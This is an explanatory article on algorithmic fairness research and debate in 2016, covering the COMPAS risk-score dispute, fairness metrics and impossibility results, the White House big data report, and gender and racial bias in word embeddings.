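# AI ethics and algorithmic fairness in 2016: COMPAS, embedding bias and new institutions

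## What did a fair algorithm mean at the start of 2016?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions treat people, and groups of people, justly. These decisions include who gets a loan, which applicants get an interview, and which defendants wait for trial in jail. An algorithm is a procedure that a computer follows. In these cases it usually produces a prediction, such as the chance that a borrower will default, and somebody then acts on it. The prediction is often a risk score, a number that estimates how likely a person is to be arrested again, for example.

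At the start of 2016, algorithmic fairness was a small research subject that also involved some lawyers and civil rights groups. During the year it became a public dispute, mainly because of COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use. But many of the ideas in that dispute already existed in January.

### How bias gets in

Suppose an employer wants software that picks out promising job applicants. Its records of past employees include details about each person, such as schooling, previous jobs and distance from the office, and label each person as a good employee or not. A learning program searches the records for the details that best separate the good employees from the rest. It produces a model, which is a rule for turning a new applicant's details into a prediction. Nobody writes a rule about race or sex, and the process doesn't depend on anyone being prejudiced.

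Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, explained this process to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, and pointed out where it can go wrong. Problems can start before anyone touches the data, because "good employee" is not a measurable quantity and someone has to choose a substitute that is, such as sales or length of stay. Reasonable people will disagree about which to use, and the choice can make a large difference to women, older workers or a racial minority.

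The labels used to train a model can also be biased. If an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a model trained on those decisions can reproduce the rejections. If managers gave disabled workers poorer reviews for equally good work, the model will be fitted to those reviews as if they were accurate, because it has no other measure of the work. Criminal justice data may have the same problem. Recidivism means reoffending, but the COMPAS data record whether a person was arrested again within two years, and an arrest depends on what the police did as well as on what the person did.

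Records can also be unrepresentative. Barocas and Selbst imagine a firm where many younger employees and a few older ones excel at the same job, but the two groups have different credentials. A model trained on the firm's records will learn to look for the younger group's credentials, because most of its examples have them. Gizmodo's *How Algorithms Can Become as Prejudiced as People* gives a real example that Barocas used, a phone app called Street Bump that reports a pothole to the city of Boston when its user drives over one. Smartphone ownership varies across the city, so poorer neighbourhoods may send in fewer reports and get fewer repairs.

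Even a representative sample may describe people too coarsely. Employers put great weight on the reputation of an applicant's university, which is weak evidence of skill at the job. Members of some groups protected by discrimination law graduate from famous universities at lower rates, so employers who rely on reputation overlook good candidates from those groups more often. More detailed information would help, but an employer may decide that the extra accuracy isn't worth the cost.

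The most awkward case is the proxy, a factor that stands in for race or sex. Evolv, a company that sold hiring software, found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors of whether an employee would quit. Americans of different races tend to live in different neighbourhoods, so distance can also track race. Evolv dropped the factor, but Barocas and Selbst report that other companies kept it. Deleting the race column from the data doesn't solve this problem, and better data doesn't either, because the prediction may already be accurate. Barocas and Selbst concede that there is no obvious point at which a factor becomes too closely tied to race, or useful enough to keep anyway.

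An employer could deliberately look for proxies to disguise prejudice. Barocas and Selbst considered this the lesser problem, because intentional discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from an expensive way to hide it.

### Counting the mistakes

To find out whether a model makes mistakes, someone has to compare its predictions with what happened. In an invented group of 100 defendants, each has a risk score, and everyone above a cutoff set by the court is labeled "higher risk". Two years later, a researcher checks who reoffended.

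| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Low risk | 10 | 42 | 52 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Four figures come out of this table.

- The base rate is the share of the group that has the outcome: 40 ÷ 100 = 40%.
- The false positive rate is the share of people with the higher-risk label among those who did not reoffend: 18 ÷ 60 = 30%.
- The false negative rate is the share of people with the low-risk label among those who did reoffend: 10 ÷ 40 = 25%.
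- The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of people who reoffended among those with the higher-risk label: 30 ÷ 48 = 62.5%.

The 18 people who got the higher-risk label but did not reoffend count in two of these figures. They are 30% of the 60 people who did not reoffend, which is the false positive rate, and 37.5% of the 48 people who got the label, which is the share for whom it was wrong. A defendant who is never going to reoffend has every reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge who sees a higher-risk label will want to know how often such labels are right, which is the PPV.

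If the court uses the same score for a second group of defendants, of another race, what should be equal between the two groups?

One answer is statistical parity, which requires that the same share of each group get the higher-risk label. In the first group 48% have the label, so 48% of the second group should have it too. Nobody has to wait two years to check, because the criterion doesn't depend on what people went on to do. Some will see leaving out outcomes as its great weakness, while others will see it as a strength, at least where they distrust the records of what people did.

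The remaining criteria all depend on outcomes. A score has calibration if the same score goes with the same rate of reoffending in every group: when 60% of the white defendants with a score of 7 reoffend, so do 60% of the Black defendants with a score of 7, and likewise for every other score. Predictive parity is equal PPV across groups at a given cutoff. It concerns only the label, so a court could check it without seeing the scores underneath. Error rate balance is equal false positive and false negative rates across groups, here 30% and 25% in both. (Its other name, equalized odds, dates from later in 2016.)

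Each of these sounds like something a decent system would have, and a person who calls a score "unbiased" could mean any of them.

### Researchers and lawyers before 2016

American law had its own test, disparate impact, decades before the software existed. Disparate impact is a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. In employment, the relevant statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Barocas and Selbst described the three stages of a case in their testimony. First, the plaintiff shows the disproportionate effect. The employer may then reply that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the plaintiff can still point to a less discriminatory practice that would have served as well.

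Data mining creates difficulties at the second stage. Federal guidelines let an employer defend a selection procedure with statistical evidence that it predicts job performance, and data mining is designed to make predictions. Barocas and Selbst therefore sort the problem models into those that are "not good enough" and those that are "too good". Existing law can, at least in theory, deal with a model that predicts badly because its data are skewed. But if commuting distance does predict quitting, and quitting matters to the job, the employer can use the model's accuracy as a defence.

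In the law review article *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) concluded that remedying this impact would require rethinking what "discrimination" and "fairness" mean. They traced the difficulty to a conflict between two theories of what discrimination law is for. On the anticlassification view, decision-makers should not sort people by race or sex. On the antisubordination view, the law should undo the lower standing of disadvantaged groups. Repairing a model may well mean looking at race, which is welcome under antisubordination but forbidden under anticlassification.

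In computer science, *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, proposed a definition of fairness based on individuals instead of groups, in which similar people should get similar treatment. Let *d*(*x*, *y*) measure how much two people *x* and *y* differ for the task at hand, and let *M*(*x*) be the probabilities with which the system gives *x* each possible outcome. The system is fair if the distance between *M*(*x*) and *M*(*y*) is never larger than *d*(*x*, *y*). Two applicants who are nearly alike as credit risks must then have nearly the same chance of a loan.

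By "awareness" Dwork and colleagues meant taking group membership into account, since trying to be fair by ignoring it fails when other data act as proxies for it. They also objected that statistical parity would let a firm interview equal shares of two groups, deliberately pick weak candidates from one, and later cite their poor results as a reason to hire fewer people from that group. The definition about individuals rules this out, but it requires someone to choose *d*. That means deciding which differences between two people count, which was already much of what people disagreed about.

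Measurements of actual harm were scarcer than definitions of fairness. The best known came from Latanya Sweeney of Harvard, whose *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013) examined the ads that Google delivered with searches for 2,184 racially associated names on two websites. Some ads for public records were neutral, while others suggested that the person had an arrest record. On the site that carried more of the ads, a Black-identifying name was 25% more likely to bring up an arrest ad. There were exceptions, such as Dustin, a name that mostly white parents choose, which drew arrest ads 81% of the time on one site and 100% on the other.

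The advertiser maintained that it had given Google the same text for groups of surnames, regardless of first name. If that is right, the difference arose during ad delivery. Users' clicks may have caused it, since a system that favours the wording people click on will pick up their prejudices. Sweeney's study shows the disparity but leaves open who or what caused it.

Researchers on these problems met at FAT/ML (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning), a small workshop first held in December 2014 alongside a much larger machine learning conference. (A full conference under the Association for Computing Machinery came later, and Luminate's *Advancing our understanding of the impacts of algorithmic systems* announces a three-year, $500,000 grant to it.) In 2014 a coalition of civil rights organisations also published principles for the era of big data, the usual term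 then for mining large collections of personal records. *Civil Rights, Big Data, and Our Algorithmic Future*, a report by Rieke, Robinson and Yu, followed that year and covered automated decisions about jobs, healthcare, housing, education and criminal justice. In January 2016 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, published a report on how commercial big data affects low-income and underserved people.

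### The White House report of May 2016

On 4 May 2016 the White House published a short report, *Big Data: A Report on Algorithmic Systems, Opportunity, and Civil Rights*. Megan Smith, the government's chief technology officer, DJ Patil, its chief data scientist, and Cecilia Muñoz, director of the Domestic Policy Council, introduced it as a sequel to the first White House big data report, from 2014. According to their announcement, reproduced in The Living Library's *Big Risks, Big Opportunities*, the report was meant to identify problems and prompt research and action, and expressly not to offer remedies.

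The report begins by rejecting the belief that data-driven systems are objective. Future of Privacy Forum's *White House Releases Report on Big Data and Discrimination* summarises the report as identifying two sources of bias. The first is incomplete, outdated or unrepresentative data, which carry their errors into the result. The second is the design of the system, especially when an opaque and complicated algorithm uses personal data to reject people or narrow their options. Most of this matches what Barocas and Selbst had told the employment commission a year earlier, and it was now the official view.

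Four case studies follow, on credit, employment, higher education and criminal justice. Each covers a problem, an opportunity and a challenge, as the table of contents at Data Science Central shows. The credit study is the clearest. A conventional credit score depends on a person's history of borrowing and repaying. Many Americans have little or no such history, so lenders can't score them, and without credit they can't build one. The opportunity is to score them on other data, and Nextgov's *White House* (2016) lists phone bills, education, social media connections and even GPS location among the candidates in the report. A lender could, for example, treat ten years of phone bills paid on time as some evidence of reliability.

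The new data may exclude the same people as before. If a score draws on an applicant's connections, and those connections are themselves "largely disconnected from everyday lending", the applicant may score badly because of who they know, which is the proxy problem again. Errors also become more likely as scores draw on more sources that change from day to day. The people these scores should help have the least experience of large institutions, so someone with a sound case for a loan may not know how to get a mistake corrected.

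The employment study covers the commuting problem that Evolv had run into. It also gives an example that annoyed employers, in which a firm that screens for early experience with computers may filter out women, because on average women start using computers later than men. Fisher Phillips' *Big Data, Background Checks, and Discrimination* (2016), a note from a law firm that advises employers, objected that this was "correlation without analyzing causation". The objection is odd, because the White House officials themselves warned against mistaking correlation for causation as a design fault. In any case, a disparate impact claim starts from a rule's effect on a group, whatever the cause, and the employer's justification comes afterwards.

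The officials offered a general principle, "equal opportunity by design", meaning that developers should build in fairness from the start. Their recommendations were mostly about building up the field: money for research, a more diverse technical leadership, training across disciplines, better public understanding of data discrimination, and standards for government and business. Federal News Network adds that the National Science Foundation was to encourage data ethics in research projects and coursework. The recommendations also included some due process: people should be able to correct their data and appeal against a decision.

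The officials' most concrete recommendation was "algorithmic auditing and external testing of big data systems". They also called for research into machine learning that limits disparate impact or has "fairness properties" built in, but did not specify which properties. An auditor with the table of 100 defendants would still have had to choose between the false positive rate and the PPV.

Civil rights groups welcomed the White House report, according to The Leadership Conference's *Civil and Human Rights Coalition Applauds Big Data and Civil Rights Report* (2016). Two other readers noticed that it contained few or no examples of actual harm, but they drew opposite conclusions. Joshua New of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank friendly to the data industry, complained in *The White House is Starting to Get it Right on Big Data* (2016) that every harm in the case studies was hypothetical,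 while several of the benefits were real. He feared that giving harms and benefits equal space would hold back systems that could reduce human bias. One benefit he cited was software that warns police departments which officers are likely to use excessive force. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, in mathbabe's *White House report on big data and civil rights* (2016), found too few examples of harms already happening. She thought there were plenty, and had a forthcoming book about them.

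New was right about the case studies, but that doesn't mean the harms were rare. In *A Catalog of Every Harm in the White House Big Data Report* (2014), his own think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, had accepted Sweeney's result as one of two concrete harms in the first White House report. Sweeney could do her study because anyone can type a name into a search engine. Outsiders can't query a lender's or a court's scoring model that way, and few had tried to test one by other means. On 23 May 2016, nineteen days after the 2016 White House report, the news organisation ProPublica published a test of COMPAS.

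## Was the COMPAS risk score biased against Black defendants?

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product of Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending, where 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. The ProPublica article *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) begins with two arrests in Florida. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, and a friend had grabbed a child's bicycle and a scooter worth $80 in total. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted tools worth $86.35 and had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS rated Borden high risk and Prater low risk. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for stealing from a warehouse.

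Two cases can't show much about a score that thousands of people receive, and Northpointe wouldn't disclose how it calculated the score. Its questionnaire has 137 items, such as whether a parent ever went to prison and how many friends take drugs, and none is about race. Most of the items concern a defendant's needs and don't enter the risk score, according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*. Without the formula, ProPublica had to judge COMPAS by its results.

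### ProPublica's count

Broward County, Florida, uses COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people the county had scored in 2013 and 2014. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, its reporters kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and checked whether each person was arrested again within two years. They didn't count traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court date. In a random sample of 400 cases, just under 4% had matching errors. The reporters then set out to remove everyone with less than two years of records, which left 7,214 people, and counted any score of 5 or above as higher risk.

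Of these people, 6,150 were Black or white.

| | Low risk, did not reoffend | Higher risk, did not reoffend | Low risk, reoffended | Higher risk, reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 990 | 805 | 532 | 1,369 |
| White | 1,139 | 349 | 461 | 505 |

Among the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, 805 had the higher-risk label, a false positive rate of 45%. The rate for white defendants was 23% (349 of 1,488). White defendants had the higher false negative rate, with 461 of 966 reoffenders receiving a low score (48%), compared with 532 of 1,901 Black reoffenders (28%).

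ProPublica also tested whether criminal records could explain the difference. It used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a higher-risk label while the others stay fixed. Black defendants were 45% more likely to get the label when age, sex, previous offences, the seriousness of the charge and later reoffending were held fixed.

The published coefficients imply that that figure describes a man aged 25 to 45 on a felony charge, with no previous offences and no later arrest. His chance of a higher-risk label is 18% if he is white and 26% if he is Black. With five previous offences, the chances are 45% and 57%, so the relative difference drops to about a quarter. ProPublica also sorted ages into only three bands. If Black defendants tend to be younger within each band, some of the apparent effect of race is an effect of age.

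### The replies

Northpointe responded with a 37-page critique, and the same table is enough to show its main point. COMPAS labeled 2,174 Black defendants higher-risk, of whom 805 (37%) did not reoffend, and 854 white defendants, of whom 349 (41%) did not. The label was therefore wrong about equally often for both races, and slightly more often for white defendants, which roughly satisfies a standard called predictive parity. In a passage ProPublica quotes, Northpointe called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently.

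Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp defended COMPAS in September 2016 in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They argued that ProPublica had ignored the accepted standards for detecting test bias, which come from educational and psychological testing and amount to checking calibration. COMPAS did well on this check. Among low-risk defendants, 29% of white and 35% of Black people were arrested again. The figures were 53% and 56% for medium risk, and 73% and 75% for high risk. Once a regression included the score, adding race did not significantly improve the prediction.

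They were right that ProPublica had made too much of a borderline result (*p* = 0.0578) from a sample of over 10,000 people. They also pointed out that Northpointe had developed the recidivism scale for people under supervision after their cases were decided, not for people awaiting trial. That's a reasonable complaint, but mostly about Broward County, which was using it before trial.

Flores and colleagues objected to ProPublica's decision to combine medium and high scores, but their own recalculation widened the relative gap between Black and white defendants. When they counted only scores of 8 and above as "high risk", the false positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The Black rate was now nearly three times the white rate, up from about twice. ProPublica had tried the same cutoff and got 16% and 5%.

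ProPublica also made a mistake when it answered Northpointe. To show that it hadn't neglected base rates, it cited its regression and the likelihood ratio of a higher score, which was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. It took this to mean that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Its own table shows the opposite, with 59% of higher-scoring white defendants reoffending, compared with 63% of higher-scoring Black defendants. A likelihood ratio measures how much a higher score changes the odds of reoffending. The score raised the odds by a larger factor for white defendants, but they started from lower odds and were still less likely to reoffend than Black defendants with a higher score.

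The better answer is that it depends on whose point of view matters. For a judge, the high-risk label was about equally reliable for both races, but a Black defendant who wasn't going to reoffend was about twice as likely to get it as a white defendant who wasn't. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased "from the perspective of the sentencer" and still be biased from the defendant's. Northpointe had dismissed the wrong predictions as having no practical use to people working in criminal justice. That may be true for them, but the errors matter to defendants because the score affects who goes to jail.

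### Why both sides could be right

False positive rates can differ between two groups even when every risk score is exactly correct. Suppose everyone in the first group has a 55% chance of reoffending, everyone in the second has a 45% chance, and the court labels anyone above 50% as higher risk. Everyone in the first group gets the label, including the 45% who won't reoffend, so the false positive rate is 100%. No one in the second group gets it, so the rate there is zero.

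Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the conflict into an equation. Let *p* be a group's base rate. The share of the group that correctly gets the higher-risk label is *p* × (1 − FNR), where FNR is the false negative rate. The share that wrongly gets it is (1 − *p*) × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. The ratio of wrong labels to right ones must also equal (1 − PPV)/PPV, by the definition of positive predictive value. Put these together and solve for the false positive rate:

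FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This holds for any group and any method of labeling. Suppose two groups both have a PPV of 0.61 and a false negative rate of 0.35. The last two terms multiply to about 0.42 in both. If the base rate is 0.51, as it was for Black defendants in Broward County, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1.04 and the false positive rate must be about 43%. If it is 0.39, as it was for white defendants, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 0.64 and the false positive rate must be about 27%. Because the base rates differ, any formula that made the false positive rates equal would have to make the PPVs or the false negative rates unequal.

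Chouldechova calculated that if both the PPV and the false positive rate for Black defendants had to match the white figures, the false negative rate for Black defendants would have to rise from 28% to around 70%. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to give up equal PPV, for example by using a different cutoff for each group.

She also didn't think the equation justified the disparity. If a higher-risk label meant 100 extra days in jail, then among defendants who were not going to reoffend, Black defendants would spend about three weeks longer there, on average, than white defendants. The difference in false positive rates persisted among people with few previous offences and among those charged only with misdemeanours. It was smaller, but still present, in a regression that used each defendant's age instead of ProPublica's age bands. In that regression, among people who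 did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk label were 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

Someone might hope to escape by dropping the label and giving judges the scores themselves. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this doesn't help. They treat a score as a probability and ask for three things:

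- calibration within each group, so that of the people given a score of 0.3, 30% reoffend;
- the same average score in both groups for people who do not reoffend;
- the same average score in both groups for people who do.

They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if perfect prediction is possible or the two groups have equal base rates.

The proof is short. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who reoffend, so the group's average score equals its base rate *p*. Now let *x* be the average score of people who do not reoffend and *y* the average score of people who do. The group's average score is a weighted mix of the two, so

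(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, or equivalently *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*).

The second and third conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. With the Broward base rates, *x* must then equal both 1.04(1 − *y*) and 0.64(1 − *y*). This is possible only if *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and the conflict would disappear.

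COMPAS is far from perfect at prediction. Given one person who reoffended and one who didn't, it scored the reoffender higher about 71% of the time in the analysis by Flores and colleagues, compared with 50% for guessing. Even nearly meeting the three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the argument applies whether or not a computer made the estimates. A judge who estimates risk by instinct faces the same conflict, although the judge's estimates are harder to audit.

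### Equalising the errors

A court can still make error rates equal across groups if it is willing to give up something else. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, October 2016) describes a method that adjusts an existing score without access to its formula. Each possible cutoff gives a group a pair of error rates. The method selects a pair that both groups can reach, usually with a different cutoff for each group. Often one cutoff per group isn't enough, because the score predicts better for one group than for the other. The method then uses two cutoffs within a group and decides by a weighted coin toss for people whose scores fall between them.

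Hardt and colleagues tried this on 301,536 credit scores from 2003. A lender using one cutoff for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum possible profit, while a lender with equal error rates across four racial groups kept 80.2%. Much of the loss arises because the method has to predict as badly for every group as for the group that is hardest to predict. Hardt and colleagues regard the loss as a useful incentive, since the lender bears it and can reduce it by collecting better data. In criminal justice the harm would fall on other people, including defendants jailed by a random draw and victims of crimes by people the court released. Two defendants with the same score could also get different labels because of their race, which the anticlassification view of discrimination law forbids.

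Hardt and colleagues use two imaginary scores to show the limits of what unequal error rates prove. One combines an applicant's financial history with a stand-in for race, such as the language spoken at home. The other uses only income, which differs by race. Most people would call the first racial profiling and would be less troubled by the second. But Hardt and colleagues choose the numbers so that race, score and outcome are related in exactly the same way in both cases. No test based only on those three things can distinguish the two scores, whether it compares error rates, as ProPublica did, or checks calibration. Unequal error rates are a good reason to look at what went into a score, but outsiders couldn't see what went into COMPAS.

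### Problems with the data

Everyone in this dispute counted arrests, because nobody has a full record of crimes. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many of the people who "did not reoffend" may have escaped arrest. This would matter less for comparing races if police caught everyone at the same rate. But if they catch Black offenders more often, white defendants with a given score commit more crime than the records show, and a score that looks calibrated on arrests is too harsh on Black defendants. This is the most serious weakness in Northpointe's defence, and no analysis of the Broward file alone can settle whether police do catch Black offenders more often.

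The file also contains a mistake, which Matias Barenstein identified in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). In applying its two-year rule, ProPublica dropped people scored too recently to have two full years of records, but only if they had no new arrest. The file therefore has too many reoffenders, and correcting it lowers the overall base rate from 45% to 36%. The PPV falls too, so the higher-risk label was wrong more often than either side's figures suggest. ProPublica's main finding still holds because the false positive and false negative rates hardly change. Each is a share of people with the same outcome, and having too many reoffenders in the file doesn't much affect what share of them had low scores.

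COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. In ProPublica's data, 61% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women with the same rating, so a judge who took the rating at face value would have been too hard on women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County didn't use. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the same data to compare Hispanic defendants with everyone else, and argued that tools developed mainly on white people may not work as well for minorities.

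### COMPAS in the Wisconsin courts

In Wisconsin, judges saw COMPAS scores at sentencing, although they were supposed to use them mainly to decide who was eligible for probation or treatment. Angwin and colleagues describe the case of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor recommended a year in county jail, and Zilly's lawyer agreed to a plea deal. The judge looked at Zilly's scores, called them "about as bad as it could be", and gave him two years in state prison.

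Another Wisconsin defendant, Eric Loomis, argued that a sentence based partly on a secret formula violated his right to due process, because he couldn't check whether the score was accurate. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State v. Loomis* in July 2016 and let judges keep considering COMPAS scores, as long as the scores didn't determine the sentence. It also required the scores to come with written warnings, including that the formula is a trade secret and that studies have raised the question of whether such tools disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk.

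## Do word embeddings contain stereotypes, and can they be removed?

Search engines, translation programs and résumé-sorting software work with ordinary text, unlike COMPAS, and people put their stereotypes into text. In the summer of 2016, two groups of researchers measured those stereotypes in word embeddings, a component of much of this software. Both groups cited ProPublica's COMPAS story and found much the same stereotypes, but they disagreed about whether anyone should try to remove them.

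### Words as vectors

A word embedding assigns each word a vector, which is a list of numbers. A program builds the embedding from a large body of text and gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. "Nurse" and "doctor" both appear near "hospital" and "patient", so they get similar vectors, even though the program is not given a definition of either word.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two vectors *u* and *v* it is

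cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|),

where *u* · *v* means multiplying the vectors number by number and adding up the results, and |*u*| is the length of *u*. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. If every vector has length 1, it is simply *u* · *v*.

Differences between vectors also carry information. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word, excluding those three, is "queen". The same arithmetic completes "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to" with "Japan". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) tried it on a popular embedding built from Google News articles, with 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases. The embedding completed "man is to computer programmer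 as woman is to" with "homemaker".

Because a single analogy could be a fluke, Bolukbasi and colleagues had a program list the 150 word pairs whose vector difference was most nearly parallel to the difference between "she" and "he". Ten American crowd workers judged each pair. At least half of them called 29 of the pairs (19%) stereotyped, including "sewing" and "carpentry" and "nurse" and "surgeon", and at least half called 72 appropriate, such as "queen" and "king". Similarly, the closer an occupation was to "she" relative to "he", the more likely the workers were to think of it as a woman's job (correlation 0.51).

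An embedding can capture a stereotype that counting which words occur together would miss. "Male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", because writers mention what is unusual, so a simple count would make nursing look male. An embedding draws on all the contexts in which a word appears, and it puts "nurse" closer to "woman" than to "man".

Bolukbasi and colleagues worried about what software would do with these associations. They gave the hypothetical example of a search engine that uses an embedding to find the web pages of computer science students. If two pages are identical except that one belongs to John and the other to Mary, John's page ranks higher because the embedding places "John" closer to computing terms. They didn't test a real search engine.

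### Taking gender out of a vector

Their main remedy, hard debiasing, starts by finding a gender direction. They took ten pairs of words, including she–he, woman–man, daughter–son and Mary–John, and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair. The ten differences are not quite parallel, partly because some words have other uses ("man the station"). They therefore used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find a single direction that accounts for most of the variation among the differences. The vector of length 1 in this direction is called *g*.

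The neutralize step removes the gender part from every word that ought to be neutral, and then restores the vector's length to 1:

*w*′ = (*w* − (*w* · *g*)*g*) / |*w* − (*w* · *g*)*g*|.

An invented embedding with only three numbers per word is enough to see how this works. Let the first number be gender, and let

- she = (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- he = (−0.8, 0.6, 0)
- nurse = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

The similarity between "nurse" and "she" is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. Between "nurse" and "he" it is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. Neutralizing sets the first number of "nurse" to zero, which leaves (0, 0.8, 0), and restoring the length gives (0, 1, 0). Its similarity to both "she" and "he" is now 0.6.

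That was easy because "she" and "he" differ only in gender here. Real pairs differ in other ways too. "Babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and some of that gap would survive neutralizing. The equalize step therefore gives both words of a pair the same non-gender part. If *ν* is the average of the two words with its gender component removed, the new vectors are

*ν* + √(1 − |*ν*|²) *g* and *ν* − √(1 − |*ν*|²) *g*.

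After hard debiasing, paired words such as "grandfather" and "grandmother" both have length 1, and every gender-neutral word is equally close to both. This erases some real distinctions. For example, "grandfather" can also mean to exempt someone from a new regulation, while "grandmother" has no such meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues also offered a softer version that keeps more of the original distances, but it removed fewer stereotypes.

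People still have to decide which words should keep their gender. The researchers used dictionary definitions to pick 218 by hand, then trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449. They admitted that the choice was partly subjective because a word like "rabbi" is male in some congregations and not in others.

After hard debiasing, crowd workers judged 6% of the generated analogies to be stereotyped, down from 19%. The embedding now completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse". Scores on two word-similarity benchmarks barely changed, going from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, and the score on an analogy benchmark stayed at 57.0.

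Part of the fall from 19% to 6% is a mathematical consequence of the method. The program generates analogies by looking for pairs of words whose difference is parallel to she − he, and two words can't differ in that way once the procedure has removed the gender component from both. The crowd test therefore mostly confirmed that the procedure worked as designed.

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that stereotypes could also link neutral words to each other. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to gender. After debiasing, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations nearest the softball end. They called this result promising, but they had no independent way to check how much of this indirect bias was left.

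### A psychological test for text

The second paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), appeared in August and adapted its method from psychology. (*Science* published a version in 2017 without "necessarily" in the title.) In the Implicit Association Test (IAT), people sort words as fast as they can, and psychologists treat a faster pairing, such as flowers with pleasant words, as a sign of a stronger mental association. The paper's Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces reaction time with cosine similarity.

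WEAT uses two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, say flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*, say pleasant and unpleasant words. For each target word *w*, it compares the average similarity to each attribute set:

*s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) = mean of cos(*w*, *a*) over *A* − mean of cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*.

In the three-number example, with "she" as *A* and "he" as *B*, "nurse" has *s* = 0.96 before neutralizing and 0 afterwards. The effect size then compares the two target sets:

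effect size = (mean of *s* over *X* − mean of *s* over *Y*) / (standard deviation of *s* over all the target words).

The maximum is 2. To see whether chance could explain a result, the researchers shuffled the target words into two new sets of equal size and calculated how often the shuffled sets differed by more than the real ones.

They ran WEAT on GloVe, an embedding built from 840 billion words of web text, using word lists from published psychological studies.

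| Association | Effect size in the embedding | Effect size in people |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| White names pleasant, Black names unpleasant | 1.41 | 1.17 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 1.81 | 0.72 |

An effect size is a difference divided by a spread, and the human studies and WEAT use different spreads, so the last row doesn't show that the embedding is two and a half times as biased as people are. The human studies use the variation among people, tens of thousands of them for career and family, while WEAT uses the variation among words, in this case eight male and eight female names. The embedding blends the writing of a vast number of people into one set of vectors, so nobody can tell from it how much those people differ.

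The embedding also reflected facts. For 50 occupations, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how strongly the occupation's name was associated with female terms and the share of American workers in that job who were women. They used the same kind of measurement for stereotypes, so no one can tell from the score for "nurse" alone whether it reflects a prejudice or a labour statistic.

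They reported finding every bias they looked for from the psychological literature, and a second embedding, built from news, gave similar results. Later results were less uniform. *Are We Consistently Biased?* (Lauscher and Glavaš, 2019) compared several methods of building an embedding from the same text, English Wikipedia. The career and family effect was between 1.75 and 1.83 in GloVe, CBOW and fastText. The effects for Black and white names were between 1.16 and 1.40 in GloVe, but slightly negative and not statistically significant in CBOW and fastText. How much racial bias an embedding contains therefore depends on the method as well as the text.

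### Should anyone correct the vectors?

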